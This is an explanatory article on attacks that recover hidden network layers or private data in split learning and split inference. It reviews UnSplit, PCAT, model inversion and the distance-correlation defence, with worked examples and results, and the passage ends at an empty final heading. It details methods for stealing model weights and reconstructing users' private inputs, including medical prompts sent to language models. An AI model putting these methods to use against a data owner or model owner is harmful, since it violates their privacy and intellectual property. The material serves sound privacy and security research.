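# Recovering the other party's layers in split learning and split inference

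## How a network is split, and what it means to recover a hidden layer

Split learning trains a neural network on two computers, neither of which holds the whole network. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of learned numbers, called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A client, such as a hospital or a phone, runs the first few layers on its own data, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. The client sends the server the output of its last layer but keeps the data. Split inference divides a trained network in the same way, so every prediction requires both computers.

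Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, designed the protocol for fields such as health care and finance, where data owners often lack computing power and may not hand their records to someone who has it. To protect both sides, they required that the data owner keep its data and that the server's operator control the architecture and withhold some of the weights needed to use the network. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, promised that the method shares neither raw data nor "model details". *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks by Khan and Michalas (2025), lists keeping each party's model confidential as one of split learning's four primary goals. Whether the cut protects the model is a separate question from whether it protects the data, although recovering one often helps an attacker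 recover the other.

### One batch, there and back

The cut layer is the point where the network divides. The client layers, f, come before the cut, and the server layers, g, come after it. In the simplest arrangement, a batch of training examples goes through these steps.

1. The client runs its inputs x through its own layers and gets z = f(x), the cut-layer activations. Many papers call them "smashed data".
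2. The client sends z to the server, together with the labels y, the correct answers for the batch.
3. The server runs its layers on z to get a prediction ŷ = g(z), and computes the loss, a number that measures how far ŷ is from y.
4. The server works backwards through its layers to find the gradient of the loss: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It carries the calculation back as far as the cut, which gives the gradient with respect to z.
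5. The server sends that last gradient to the client.
6. The client continues the calculation through its own layers. Both sides then move their weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the client and server each hold a single weight, 2 for the client and 0.5 for the server, and the input is 3. In one training step, the server receives the client's activation, 2 × 3 = 6, and the label, 5. It predicts 0.5 × 6 = 3. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient with respect to the activation is (3 − 5) × 0.5 = −1, which is all the server sends back. The client multiplies this by its input to get a gradient of −3 for its own weight. The server's gradient for its own weight is (3 − 5) × 6 = −12. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 2.03 and 0.62, and the next prediction for the same input is about 3.78.

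Because the chain rule lets each side compute its share of the derivatives separately, split training gives the same result as training on one machine. Gupta and Raskar checked this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and got 92.43% accuracy, against 92.45% for the undivided network. Split learning can also require much less computation from each client than federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and a server averages the copies. In a test with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report about 0.15 teraflops per client, against 29.4 for federated learning.

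Split inference uses only the forward pass. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, describe the usual system: the client computes the activations, and the cloud turns them into an output and returns it to the user. Neither side computes gradients or updates weights. An attacker can therefore collect months of traffic that all gives evidence about the same hidden weights, but doesn't get the additional information that gradients carry.

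### The common arrangements

Sending labels to the server is often unacceptable, since a label may be a diagnosis. The U-shaped split avoids this by giving the client the last layers as well as the first. The server runs the middle of the network and returns its output, and the client finishes the forward pass, computes the loss and sends a gradient back. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this doubles the traffic. It also explains that language models need the U-shaped split because the label at each position in a training text is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a server that receives the labels has received the text.

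Inference can be split the same way. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the two ends of a 7-billion-parameter model on a local machine and puts 28 middle layers on a cloud GPU, with about 8 kilobytes per token crossing the cut. It argues that the cloud operator cannot tell which tokens the activations represent, because the table that maps tokens to vectors stays local. This protection holds only if the operator cannot get the table another way, which it can if the model is published.

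Split learning with several clients needs a way to keep the client layers consistent. In the original scheme, the clients take turns, and each begins by loading the weights of the client that trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file from a server. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets the clients work in parallel instead. A main server runs the server layers, and a separate "fed server" averages the client layers and sends the average back to every client. In both schemes, the clients end up with much the same layers, so a main server that can enrol its own client, or persuade an existing one to share its layers, doesn't need a sophisticated attack to recover them.

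Vertical federated learning comes from a different problem, where two organisations hold different information about the same people, such as a bank with their transactions and an online shop with their purchases. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes each passive party as running a bottom model on its own features and sending the output to the active party, which holds the labels and runs the top model. When the top model has trainable weights, this is split learning on data divided by column. The labels start on the server's side of the cut rather than the client's, so an attacker in the server's position already has them.

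| Arrangement | Client holds | Client receives | Server holds | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shared | Inputs, labels, client layers | Gradient at the cut | Server layers | Activations, labels |
| U-shaped | Inputs, labels, first and last layers | Output of the middle layers; gradient at the first cut | Middle layers | Activations at the first cut; gradient at the second |
| Clients in turn | Inputs, labels, client layers | Gradient at the cut; the previous client's weights | Server layers | Activations and labels from one client at a time |
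| Split federated | Inputs, labels, a copy of the client layers | Gradient at the cut; averaged client layers | Main server: server layers. Fed server: averaged client layers | Main server: activations, labels. Fed server: each client's update |
| Vertical federated (passive party as client, active party as server) | Some features, bottom model | Gradient of its own output | Labels, top model, sometimes features of its own | Bottom-model outputs |
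| Split inference | Inputs, client layers | Final output | Server layers | Activations |

### Four things "recovered" can mean

An attacker who wants the hidden half of a network usually trains substitute layers for it. Papers then report that the hidden layers were "stolen" or "recovered", but they use these words for very different results. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies such results for attacks on whole models, and its scale also applies to halves.

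The strongest result would be recovering exactly the same weights. Jagielski and colleagues call this exact extraction and treat it as a strawman, because many different sets of weights behave identically and observing behaviour cannot distinguish them. The next strongest is recovering the same function, which means the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, even if its weights differ. Fidelity is weaker, and is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the copy and the original give the same answer, including mistakes. Accuracy is the weakest, and compares the copy with the true labels, not with the original. For a split network, the relevant measure is stitched accuracy, the test accuracy of the whole network when the substitute layers replace the hidden ones.

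Stitched accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Suppose the original is right on 90 of 100 test inputs. A copy that is also right on 90 may make its ten mistakes on different inputs, so the two would agree on only 80. A copy with 95% fidelity agrees with the original on 95 inputs, so it must be right on at least 85. High fidelity to a good model therefore implies decent accuracy, but high stitched accuracy alone is weak evidence that the substitute resembles the original layers, because it may only reflect the attacker's good training data.

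Perfect fidelity is also hard to reach by training alone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had the original's training data and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), and the best copy still reached only 93.4% fidelity. Running a test set cannot establish that a copy computes the same function as the original, so that claim needs an argument about the weights themselves. Jagielski and colleagues prove that even with both sets of weights, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

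Reconstructing the client's data falls outside this scale, because a recognisable face recovered from the activations is direct evidence about the data but only indirect evidence about the layers. Attack papers often treat data reconstruction and layer recovery together. For example, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists "functionality stealing" as one of five routes to data reconstruction.

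### Why the activations do not determine the weights

The server in the one-weight example received a 6, and it cannot determine whether that came from 2 × 3, 1 × 6 or 4 × 1.5.

The same thing happens with matrices. Suppose the client has one linear layer with weight matrix W, and write a batch of inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The server receives Z = WX. Now take any invertible matrix M. Since M⁻¹M cancels,

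(WM⁻¹)(MX) = WX = Z.

For any invertible matrix M, weights WM⁻¹ applied to inputs MX produce the same traffic as the true weights W applied to the true inputs X. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the same identity to explain why a matrix factorization is not unique without added constraints, such as requiring every entry to be nonnegative.

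Let W = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. It maps the input x = (1, 3) to the activations (2, 3). The identity matrix, which changes nothing, produces the same activations from the input (2, 3). Here M = W. A server holding (2, 3) can't tell which matrix and input produced it. For the new input (1, 1), however, the real client sends (2, 1), while the identity matrix produces (1, 1). An attacker can therefore match the observed activations exactly with substitute layers that are wrong on new data.

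Collecting more traffic does not determine M, because each new column of Z comes with a new unknown column of X. If each input has d numbers, M has d² free entries regardless of batch size. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, that is 614,656 undetermined numbers.

Nonlinear layers don't remove this ambiguity either. If M is replaced by any invertible transformation T of the inputs, applying the inverse of T and then the client function to the transformed data gives the same activations. Statisticians have long studied this problem as identifiability, the question of when observations determine the parameters behind them. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, a linear map with independent, non-Gaussian inputs can be found from its outputs, up to the order and scale of the inputs. This fails for Gaussian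 inputs, because rotating them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. For a general nonlinear map and unordered samples, independence is not enough, but extra structure, such as a time series or an auxiliary variable observed alongside the data, restores identifiability. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so an attacker on an image network cannot simply apply the linear result. Knowing the client's architecture helps because it excludes every alternative that a network of that shape cannot compute, though how much it excludes depends on the network.

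Every attack therefore needs some constraint beyond the activations. It may be a guess about what natural inputs look like, or auxiliary data, which are the attacker's own data that resemble the victim's. PCAT uses the server's own trained layers, while SDAR and FORA require substitute activations to be indistinguishable from real ones. If the constraint is wrong, the substitute layers can be wrong even when they fit everything the attacker has seen.

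### The harmless ambiguity, and an old security argument

A second kind of freedom remains even when the attacker knows a network's output for every input. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes two changes that never affect what a ReLU network computes. The first is reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights. The second is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, a unit with incoming weights (2, −1), no bias and outgoing weight 3 turns the input (1, 1) into 3. Changing the incoming weights to (4, −2) and the outgoing weight to 1.5 gives the same result for this and every other input.

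This ambiguity does not hurt the attacker, since all the versions compute the same function. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states that the scaling factors must equal 1 for the input and output units. The client's output units are at the cut, so the server can read off their order and scale. Only the order and scale of units deeper inside the client remain ambiguous.

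Gupta and Raskar nevertheless rested the secrecy of the client's weights on reordering. They stress that a rigorous analysis is beyond their scope, but they sketch an argument that the server would have to try all N! functionally equivalent orderings of a fully connected layer with N outputs. With 4,096 units, at one trial per second, that would take longer than the age of the universe. But if all N! orderings compute the same function, every one of them is a correct answer, and the server needs only one. The actual obstacle for the server is the matrix M, which the paper does not discuss.

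Thapa and colleagues later repeated this reassurance, calling it "highly unlikely" that the main server could infer the client's weights if the client's fully connected layers have enough units. They concede that the risk can be high when the client network is small, and people use split learning to keep the client network small.

### Where the secret sits

How much protection non-uniqueness gives depends on which half of the network is secret. When the secret layers are on the device, the cloud is the adversary. Papers usually assume that the cloud is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. It receives the hidden layers' output but never their input, so the full ambiguity applies. The cloud typically wants the client's data, and knowing the client layers would help it recover that data. Gupta and Raskar already acknowledged that a server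 could build a decoder for the activations if the client revealed its current weights.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a server that owns the whole language model, including the layers it has placed on the client's device. In the equation Z = WX, this server knows W and Z and has to recover only X. The attack adjusts input vectors by gradient descent for 2,000 steps to make their activations match the observed ones, then replaces each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. On six Qwen3 models, average recall of the user's prompt was between 98% and 100%, and one of the two test sets consisted of medical consultations. A server without the weights can still attack if it can query the client layers, because each query gives it a matched pair of input and activations.

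In the commercial case, the secret layers are in the cloud and the device's owner is the adversary. *SpliTEE* (2026) observes that running a language model on users' devices would solve the privacy problem but does not suit providers who want to protect their learned weights. Fan and Wang list keeping most of the parameters on the server as an advantage of split inference. SLIP, a masking protocol, likewise keeps the secret part of a language model off the device.

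The device's owner can choose the inputs to the server's hidden layers, which removes the ambiguity. If the server's part were a single linear layer whose output came back to the client, sending it the columns of the identity matrix would return the weight matrix W one column at a time. For deeper ReLU networks, Rolnick and Körding find the inputs at which the output changes slope and use them to work out the weights, up to reordering and rescaling of the neurons. Their experiments recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Larger models are protected by the number of queries needed to extract them. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks for which this number is exponential in the width.

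During training, the client may see only gradients and no outputs, but it can still sometimes infer the server's parameters. The one-weight network is a counterexample to Thapa and colleagues' conclusion that it cannot. The client knows that it sent 6 with the label 5 and received a gradient of −1. If the server's weight is v, then (6v − 5) × v = −1, so v is either 1/2 or 1/3. A second batch with a different activation shows which one is correct.

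## UnSplit: searching for the client's inputs and weights together

The most obvious constraint a server can add to the activations is auxiliary data. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) tried this on split inference, with a cloud that holds the later layers and cannot query the device. The cloud puts untrained layers, called a shadow model, in front of its own layers. It trains the shadow model on its own labelled images, keeping the later layers fixed, until the combined network classifies those images well. To reconstruct a private image, it starts from a plain grey image and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the shadow model's output matches the activations the device sent.

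He and colleagues scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. When the cloud operator knew the device's architecture and had different images from the same distribution, the score on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 with the cut after the first convolutional layer and 0.17 with the cut after the fourth. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every position in the image. When the operator had to guess the architecture, the score for the first cut fell to 0.16. Without data from the right distribution, the operator could not build a shadow model.

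In *UnSplit*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) removed the need for data like the client's. Their server knows the architecture of the client's layers but not the weights. They think it is realistic for the server to know the architecture, for example when a researcher runs the server for several hospitals. The server sends no queries and returns only correct gradients, so the client has no way to detect the attack. Feature-space hijacking, in which the server sends misleading gradients, needs data like the client's and does not yield a copy of the client's layers.

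UnSplit's main attack needs only activations, not the labels, the gradients or the server's own layers, so it applies to split inference as well as split learning.

### Two searches in alternation

The server creates substitute layers f̃ with the client's architecture and random weights θ̃, which the paper calls a clone. It also creates a guess x̃ at the client's input. It then looks for values of both that reproduce the activations z it received, using two objectives:

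x̃* = argmin over x̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), z) + λ·TV(x̃)

θ̃* = argmin over θ̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), z)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the clone's activations and the real ones. TV is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ √(|x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|² + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|²)

The pixel row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. Minimising total variation favours images with smooth regions over speckled ones. This smoothness is the attack's only assumption about what the client's data look like. The coefficient λ controls how much smoothness counts, and Erdoğan and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the three shallowest cuts and 1 for deeper ones.

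The server takes gradient steps on the input guess while holding the weights fixed, then on the weights while holding the input fixed, and repeats until the values settle. Inverting one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer.

Erdoğan and colleagues observed in their experiments that updating the inputs and weights in the same step often worked badly. A likely reason is that each gradient is computed as if the other value will stay fixed. Suppose the clone multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 2, the input guess is 3, and the real activation is 12. Raising the weight to 4 would give 12, and so would raising the input to 6, but doing both gives 24. Updating one while holding the other fixed avoids this problem. For a single convolutional layer, it also makes each search convex, which is much easier because there are no false minima.

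Alternating between the inputs and the weights doesn't show which pair is correct, though. In the example, the server ends with a weight of 2 and an input of 6 if it updates the input first, or a weight of 4 and an input of 3 if it updates the weight first. Only the architecture and the smoothness term can rule out wrong pairs.

### How well the clones classified

Erdoğan and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each has ten classes, so random guessing would be about 10% accurate. The table gives the clone's test accuracy in per cent after an attack on a fully trained client.

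| Split depth | MNIST (original 98) | Fashion-MNIST (original 88) | CIFAR-10 (original 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45 | 86.11 | 58.03 |
| 2 | 95.69 | 84.34 | 54.02 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 81.24 | 55.15 |
| 4 | 76.27 | 66.17 | 43.69 |
| 5 | 65.27 | 11.54 | 46.75 |
| 6 | 63.3 | 16.12 | 18.54 |

At depth 6, the client appears to hold only two layers with weights. The network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, and a ReLU follow each convolution, and the depth count seems to include these operations. If so, depths 1 to 3 contain one layer with weights, and the second is added at depth 4, where accuracy drops by 17 points on MNIST and 15 on Fashion-MNIST. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, describe UnSplit as deteriorating dramatically once the client has two layers, although they list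 the same UnSplit accuracies that Erdoğan and colleagues had published.

The server seems to have received very few activations. Erdoğan and colleagues attacked test images in sets of ten, with one image from each class, but they do not state how many activations they fitted each clone to. If they used one set per clone, 97.45% on MNIST would be a strong result, because the clone would have learned from the activations of only ten images and the server had no images of its own.

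Client layers can't classify anything by themselves, so the accuracy test must have used some later layers too, but the paper doesn't say whose. The obvious candidates are the server's own trained layers, which would make these figures stitched accuracies. The worst scores support that reading, because new later layers trained on labelled data for each clone could have adapted to a poor clone, and accuracy would probably not have fallen to 11.54%.

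Erdoğan and colleagues define functional similarity as performance on unseen data, so their figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, though accuracy does put limits on fidelity. On MNIST at depth 1, the original is right on about 98% of images and the clone on 97.45%, so both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 95.45%. This makes the clone close to the client in function, at least on ordinary test digits. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation guarantees agreement on only 29% of images, and the 13-point gap in accuracy means the two must disagree on at least 13%, so the clone could be anything from a bad copy to a fair one.

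None of this shows that the server found the client's weights. Suppose a network has ReLU layers and no biases, and the clone's kernels are exactly twice the client's. The clone matches the observed activations perfectly if the server's guess at the image is half as bright as the real one. On a new image, the clone's activations and final scores are all twice as large as they should be, so the predicted class is the same. The clone would therefore have 100% fidelity even though every weight is wrong. The total variation term also favours this solution, because halving an image's brightness halves its total variation.

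The quality of the reconstructed images is also a poor predictor of the clone's accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the images' mean squared error was 0.147 at both depth 3 and depth 5, but the clone's accuracy was 81.24% at one depth and 11.54% at the other.

UnSplit's reconstructed images were on average 32% more accurate than those of the 2019 query-free attack. But Erdoğan and colleagues gave neither attacker a dataset in that comparison, and the 2019 attack depends on having one. They also calculated that a server able to query the client and train a network to invert the answers would need ten or fewer queries to match UnSplit's images at every depth they tested.

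### Why it works on convolutional layers

A convolutional layer has few weights, which explains why UnSplit seems to contradict the argument that activations cannot determine both the weights and the inputs. Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, count 1,792 parameters in one layer of the UnSplit network, which matches 64 3-by-3 kernels over three colour channels, plus a bias for each kernel. A CIFAR-10 photograph adds 3,072 unknown pixel values. If the layer preserves the image's size, the server receives 65,536 numbers for that photograph, but there are only 4,864 unknowns. A fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would have over 201 million weights. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as the half-bright image shows, but it excludes most wrong ones.

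In *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without this advantage. They prove that if a client with one linear layer rotates its data and applies the opposite rotation to its starting weights, the activations it sends are unchanged at every step of training by plain gradient descent. Watching the whole training run therefore doesn't help a server that knows nothing about the data. The proof does not extend to Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. A fully connected layer can absorb any such rotation into its weights, but a convolutional layer generally cannot, because its weight matrix is mostly zeros and the rotation would fill them in.

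They then ran UnSplit against both kinds of client.

| Dataset | Client layers | Error in activations | Error in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.00000003 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers | 0.000006 | 1.398 |

When the client used fully connected layers instead of convolutional ones, the attack matched the activations much more closely but recovered far worse images. Raising λ to 100 did not make the attack succeed. The change of architecture lowered the client's accuracy by 0.26 points on MNIST and 4.3 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the image error was higher for the convolutional client, 0.37 against 0.19, even though its reconstructions looked better. Semenov and colleagues attribute this to background pixels, and it is a reason to distrust squared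 error as a measure of whether someone could recognise an image.

These tests concern images, but they also have implications for the clone. If the activations match but the inputs are wrong, the clone's weights are usually wrong too.

Semenov and colleagues also report that they could not fully reproduce UnSplit's results with its published code. With one layer on the client, the reconstructed images were good, but at deeper cuts they were much worse than expected. This directly affects the reconstruction results, not the clone accuracies, but it means the results at depth 1 are better supported than the others.

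Yao and Li adapted the attack to language models. Their server starts from the model's public weights instead of random ones, recovers the vector for each token, and looks up the nearest entry in the vocabulary. With one transformer layer of GPT-2 on the client, the attack recovered 82.57% of the tokens in the first training iteration. At that point the server's copy of the client layers is already correct, so the server doesn't have to find any hidden weights. In the second iteration, after a single update to the client, recovery fell to 0.4%.

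They attribute the collapse partly to dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so the same input gives a different output each time. Turning dropout off brought second-iteration recovery back above 80%. But dropout was also active in the first iteration, when the attack worked, and one update at their learning rate changes the weights very little, so the collapse remains hard to explain. They also blame layer normalisation, arguing that the server lacks the averages the client has stored. This is doubtful, since standard layer normalisation computes its averages from each input and stores none. Their experiments measure recovered text, not how well a clone of the client layers would perform.

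### Reading labels from a one-layer head

UnSplit's second attack targets labels that the client keeps to itself, as in a U-shaped split. The server knows the numbers it sent to the client's final layers (the head) and receives a gradient for a single training example. It builds a head of the same architecture with random weights, computes the gradient that each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the real one. With a one-layer head, the attack was 100% accurate on all three datasets.

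A random head works because the gradient depends mainly on the label. With the usual softmax and cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is correct. If the client's head predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The server's random head might predict (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Trying the first label then gives (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4), which is much closer to the client's gradient than the results for the second label, (0.3, −0.7, 0.4), and the third, (0.3, 0.3, −0.6). The gradient for the head's weights is the gradient for the scores multiplied by the head's input, which the server already has.

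The paper's formula compares gradients for the head's weights. In an ordinary U-shaped exchange, the client instead sends back the gradient with respect to the head's input, which mixes the class terms through the client's secret weights. A random head would mix them differently, so the comparison should do no better than chance. The perfect score therefore appears to apply to a client that reveals its weight gradients.

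With a two-layer head, accuracy was 9.1% on MNIST, 10.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. The attack also assumes one example per gradient, since averaging over a batch would blend the labels. Even when it succeeds, it recovers the labels but not the head. The server could train its own head on the stolen labels with ordinary supervised learning, but there would be no reason for its weights to match the client's.

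### The distance correlation defence

The best-known defence for cut-layer activations adds a second term to the training loss. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the network to minimise

α₁·dCor(X, Z) + α₂·CE(y, ŷ)

where X is a batch of inputs, Z is the batch's cut-layer activations, CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels, and the two α values set the balance between privacy and accuracy. Distance correlation, dCor, measures how strongly Z depends on X. To compute it, the client makes a table of the distance between every pair of inputs and another of the distance between every pair of activations. It then centres each table so that every row and column averages zero. Calling the centred tables A and B,

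dCor²(X, Z) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the distances between activations are always proportional to the distances between their inputs. For independent variables, it approaches 0 as the sample grows. Vepakomma and colleagues chose this measure because it has a closed formula, is differentiable and, unlike related measures, requires no choice of kernel function. They also have the client train its layers alone for a while before it sends anything, because early activations could leak data before the penalty takes effect.

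The defence is meant to stop an attacker who has some of the client's inputs and their activations, and who uses them to train a network that recovers other inputs from their activations. Model extraction is explicitly out of scope.

Tests by Gao and Zhang show why that exclusion matters. Their attack trains substitute client layers against the server's own layers. On MNIST, the network stitched from the two stayed within 3.6 points of the original's accuracy at every penalty strength they tried. At one intermediate strength, the original reached 98.10% and the stitched network 96.89%. On CIFAR-10 the gap ranged from about 7 to 14 points, but it was already 10 with no defence. The penalty changes the function the client layers compute, but the client still sends the outputs, so a server running UnSplit can fit its clone to them. A clone doesn't have to reproduce the image perfectly to be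 useful, as the half-bright example shows.

Distance correlation also doesn't account for the kind of ambiguity that made UnSplit fail on fully connected layers. Rotating a set of images leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the rotated images have a distance correlation of 1 with the originals. This is the worst possible score, even though a server with no knowledge of the data cannot undo the rotation.

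## PCAT: training a substitute client against the server's own layers

Gao and Zhang's pseudo-client attack, PCAT, uses the server's own layers, which UnSplit does not. The server has these layers in full, and training has fitted them to the client's activations. To train a substitute for the client's layers, the server needs a small set of labelled examples for the same task. The attack assumes that the server uses the same optimiser as the client, but it does not require the client's architecture or the activations the client sends.

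The attacker's assumed motive is commercial. A company with computing power and a company with data train a model together and share the revenue. If the company with computing power can replace the client layers, it can run the model alone and keep all the revenue. To do this, it only needs a complete network that gives good answers.

### What frozen server layers reveal

In the network with one weight on each side, the client's weight is 2 and the server's is 0.5, so the output always equals the input. Training both weights from scratch on this task could produce any pair whose product is 1, such as 4 and 0.25. But the server knows its own weight and can keep it fixed at 0.5 while training a substitute weight w for the client's. If it has one labelled example, with input 4 and correct answer 4, then w must satisfy 0.5 × w × 4 = 4. This gives w = 2, the client's actual weight, without using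 any of the client's activations.

The simpler version of the attack, Vanilla-PCAT, applies this idea after training has finished. The server puts randomly initialised substitute layers f̃ in front of its trained layers g and minimises

loss(g(f̃(x′)), y′)

over its own examples x′ and labels y′. The gradient passes back through g as usual, but the server updates only f̃. He and colleagues had trained their shadow model in much the same way in 2019. Gao and Zhang's contribution is to measure how few examples this takes, and to improve on it by starting earlier.

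### Training alongside the victim

The improvement comes from an experiment on copying whole models. Gao and Zhang trained a network on 100 handwritten digits and got 73.52% accuracy. Training it to match the output probabilities of a finished model, which was trained on far more digits, raised this to 82.06%. Matching that model's outputs at every stage of its training raised it to 88.44%.

A split-learning server cannot run its own images through the client layers, so it cannot train a substitute client to match their outputs on those images. But it has every intermediate version of its own layers. Each training step in the full version of PCAT therefore goes as follows.

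1. The client sends its activations and labels as usual.
2. The server picks examples with the same labels from its own set and runs them through the substitute layers.
3. The server passes both sets of activations through g and computes a separate loss for each.
4. It sends the client the ordinary gradient, and uses the gradient from its own examples to update the substitute.
5. It updates g using the client's loss only.

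The server's examples never affect g or the gradient the client receives, so the client has nothing to detect. With one image of each digit, a network trained alone reached 51.33% accuracy, Vanilla-PCAT reached 83.05%, and the full PCAT reached 90.7%.

Choosing examples with matching labels, which the paper calls label alignment, makes the two gradients more alike. On MNIST with 25 images per class, label alignment cut the gap between the stitched network and the original from 1.95 points to 1.09. On CIFAR-10 with 100 per class, the gap fell from 9.06 points to 6.01. In a U-shaped split, the server has no labels to match, so it picks examples at random.

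The other refinement is to start training the substitute late, because the server layers are close to random in the first few batches and can push it in a bad direction. Skipping the first 100 batches raised accuracy on MNIST from 89.57% to 91.05% with one image per class. Starting much later misses useful stages of training, though even a badly timed start beat Vanilla-PCAT. Gao and Zhang advise starting when the victim's test accuracy begins to rise and its loss begins to fall. A real server can observe only the loss, since measuring test accuracy would require running test images through the client.

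### How well the substitutes worked

The main experiments used LeNet-5, a small network for digits, and two larger image networks, VGG16 and MobileNet. Tiny ImageNet has 200 object classes, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when the client holds what the paper calls two layers.

| Dataset and network | Server's images per class | Trained alone | Vanilla-PCAT | PCAT | Original |
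|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 5 | 63.38 | 91.67 | 96.89 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 250 | 74.16 | 85.62 | 89.48 | 93.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 10 | 13.62 | 69.8 | 73.46 | About 80 |

The Tiny ImageNet result is the most striking because 2,000 images were almost useless by themselves. But the server was replacing only a small part of each network, since it already held about 96% of LeNet-5's weights and 98% of VGG16's, judging by the layer sizes.

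The phrase "a few examples" is also accurate only for digits. With one image per class, PCAT reached 90.77% accuracy on MNIST and 45.40% on Tiny ImageNet, rising to 97.91% and 77.11% with 25 images per class. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 49.03% with ten per class. The 89.48% in the table required 2,500 labelled photographs, enough for the server to train a model with 74% accuracy on its own.

In all three experiments, the server's images came from the client's own training set. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which introduced a rival attack called FORA, criticises PCAT for this dependence on private data. Gao and Zhang also tested less similar images on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower with CIFAR-10 images the client had not used, and lower still with ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The dependence looks slight on MNIST, since ten outside images per digit gave 98.01% accuracy in a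 separate experiment.

Missing classes did little harm on MNIST. When the substitute was trained without any 3s, the stitched network still recognised 94.95% of them, against 78.91% for Vanilla-PCAT and 99.11% for the original network. Overall accuracy stayed above 90% with four digits missing. The server layers have already learned to recognise a 3 from the client's activations, so the substitute only has to produce similar activations for a 3, using strokes and curves it learned from other digits. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, where PCAT trained without deer images recognised 70.2% of deer, compared with 95.2% for the original network.

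Giving the client more of the network weakened the attack. With MobileNet cut at four successively deeper positions, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 79.01%, 78.23%, 75.33% and 68.63%.

The attack can work without the server knowing the client's architecture, provided that the substitute is complex enough. On MNIST, adding an extra convolution to the substitute made almost no difference (97.13%, against 97.17% with the client's own architecture), but a substitute with one convolution instead of two reached only 73.60%. On CIFAR-10, a substitute with the client's architecture reached 88.90%, and one built from residual blocks instead reached 84.96%.

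For a U-shaped split, the server trains substitutes for both ends at once. With 25 images per class on MNIST, the resulting network was 96.98% accurate. The server can also guess the private labels by feeding the client's real activations through its own layers and the substitute head. With a two-layer head, these guesses were 96.58% accurate on MNIST, where UnSplit's label attack had done no better than chance.

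Small differences between these results deserve little weight. At the shallower cut on CIFAR-10, PCAT scored 91.10% with 50 images per class in one experiment but 86.50% with 100 per class in another, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs.

### What the server layers leave open

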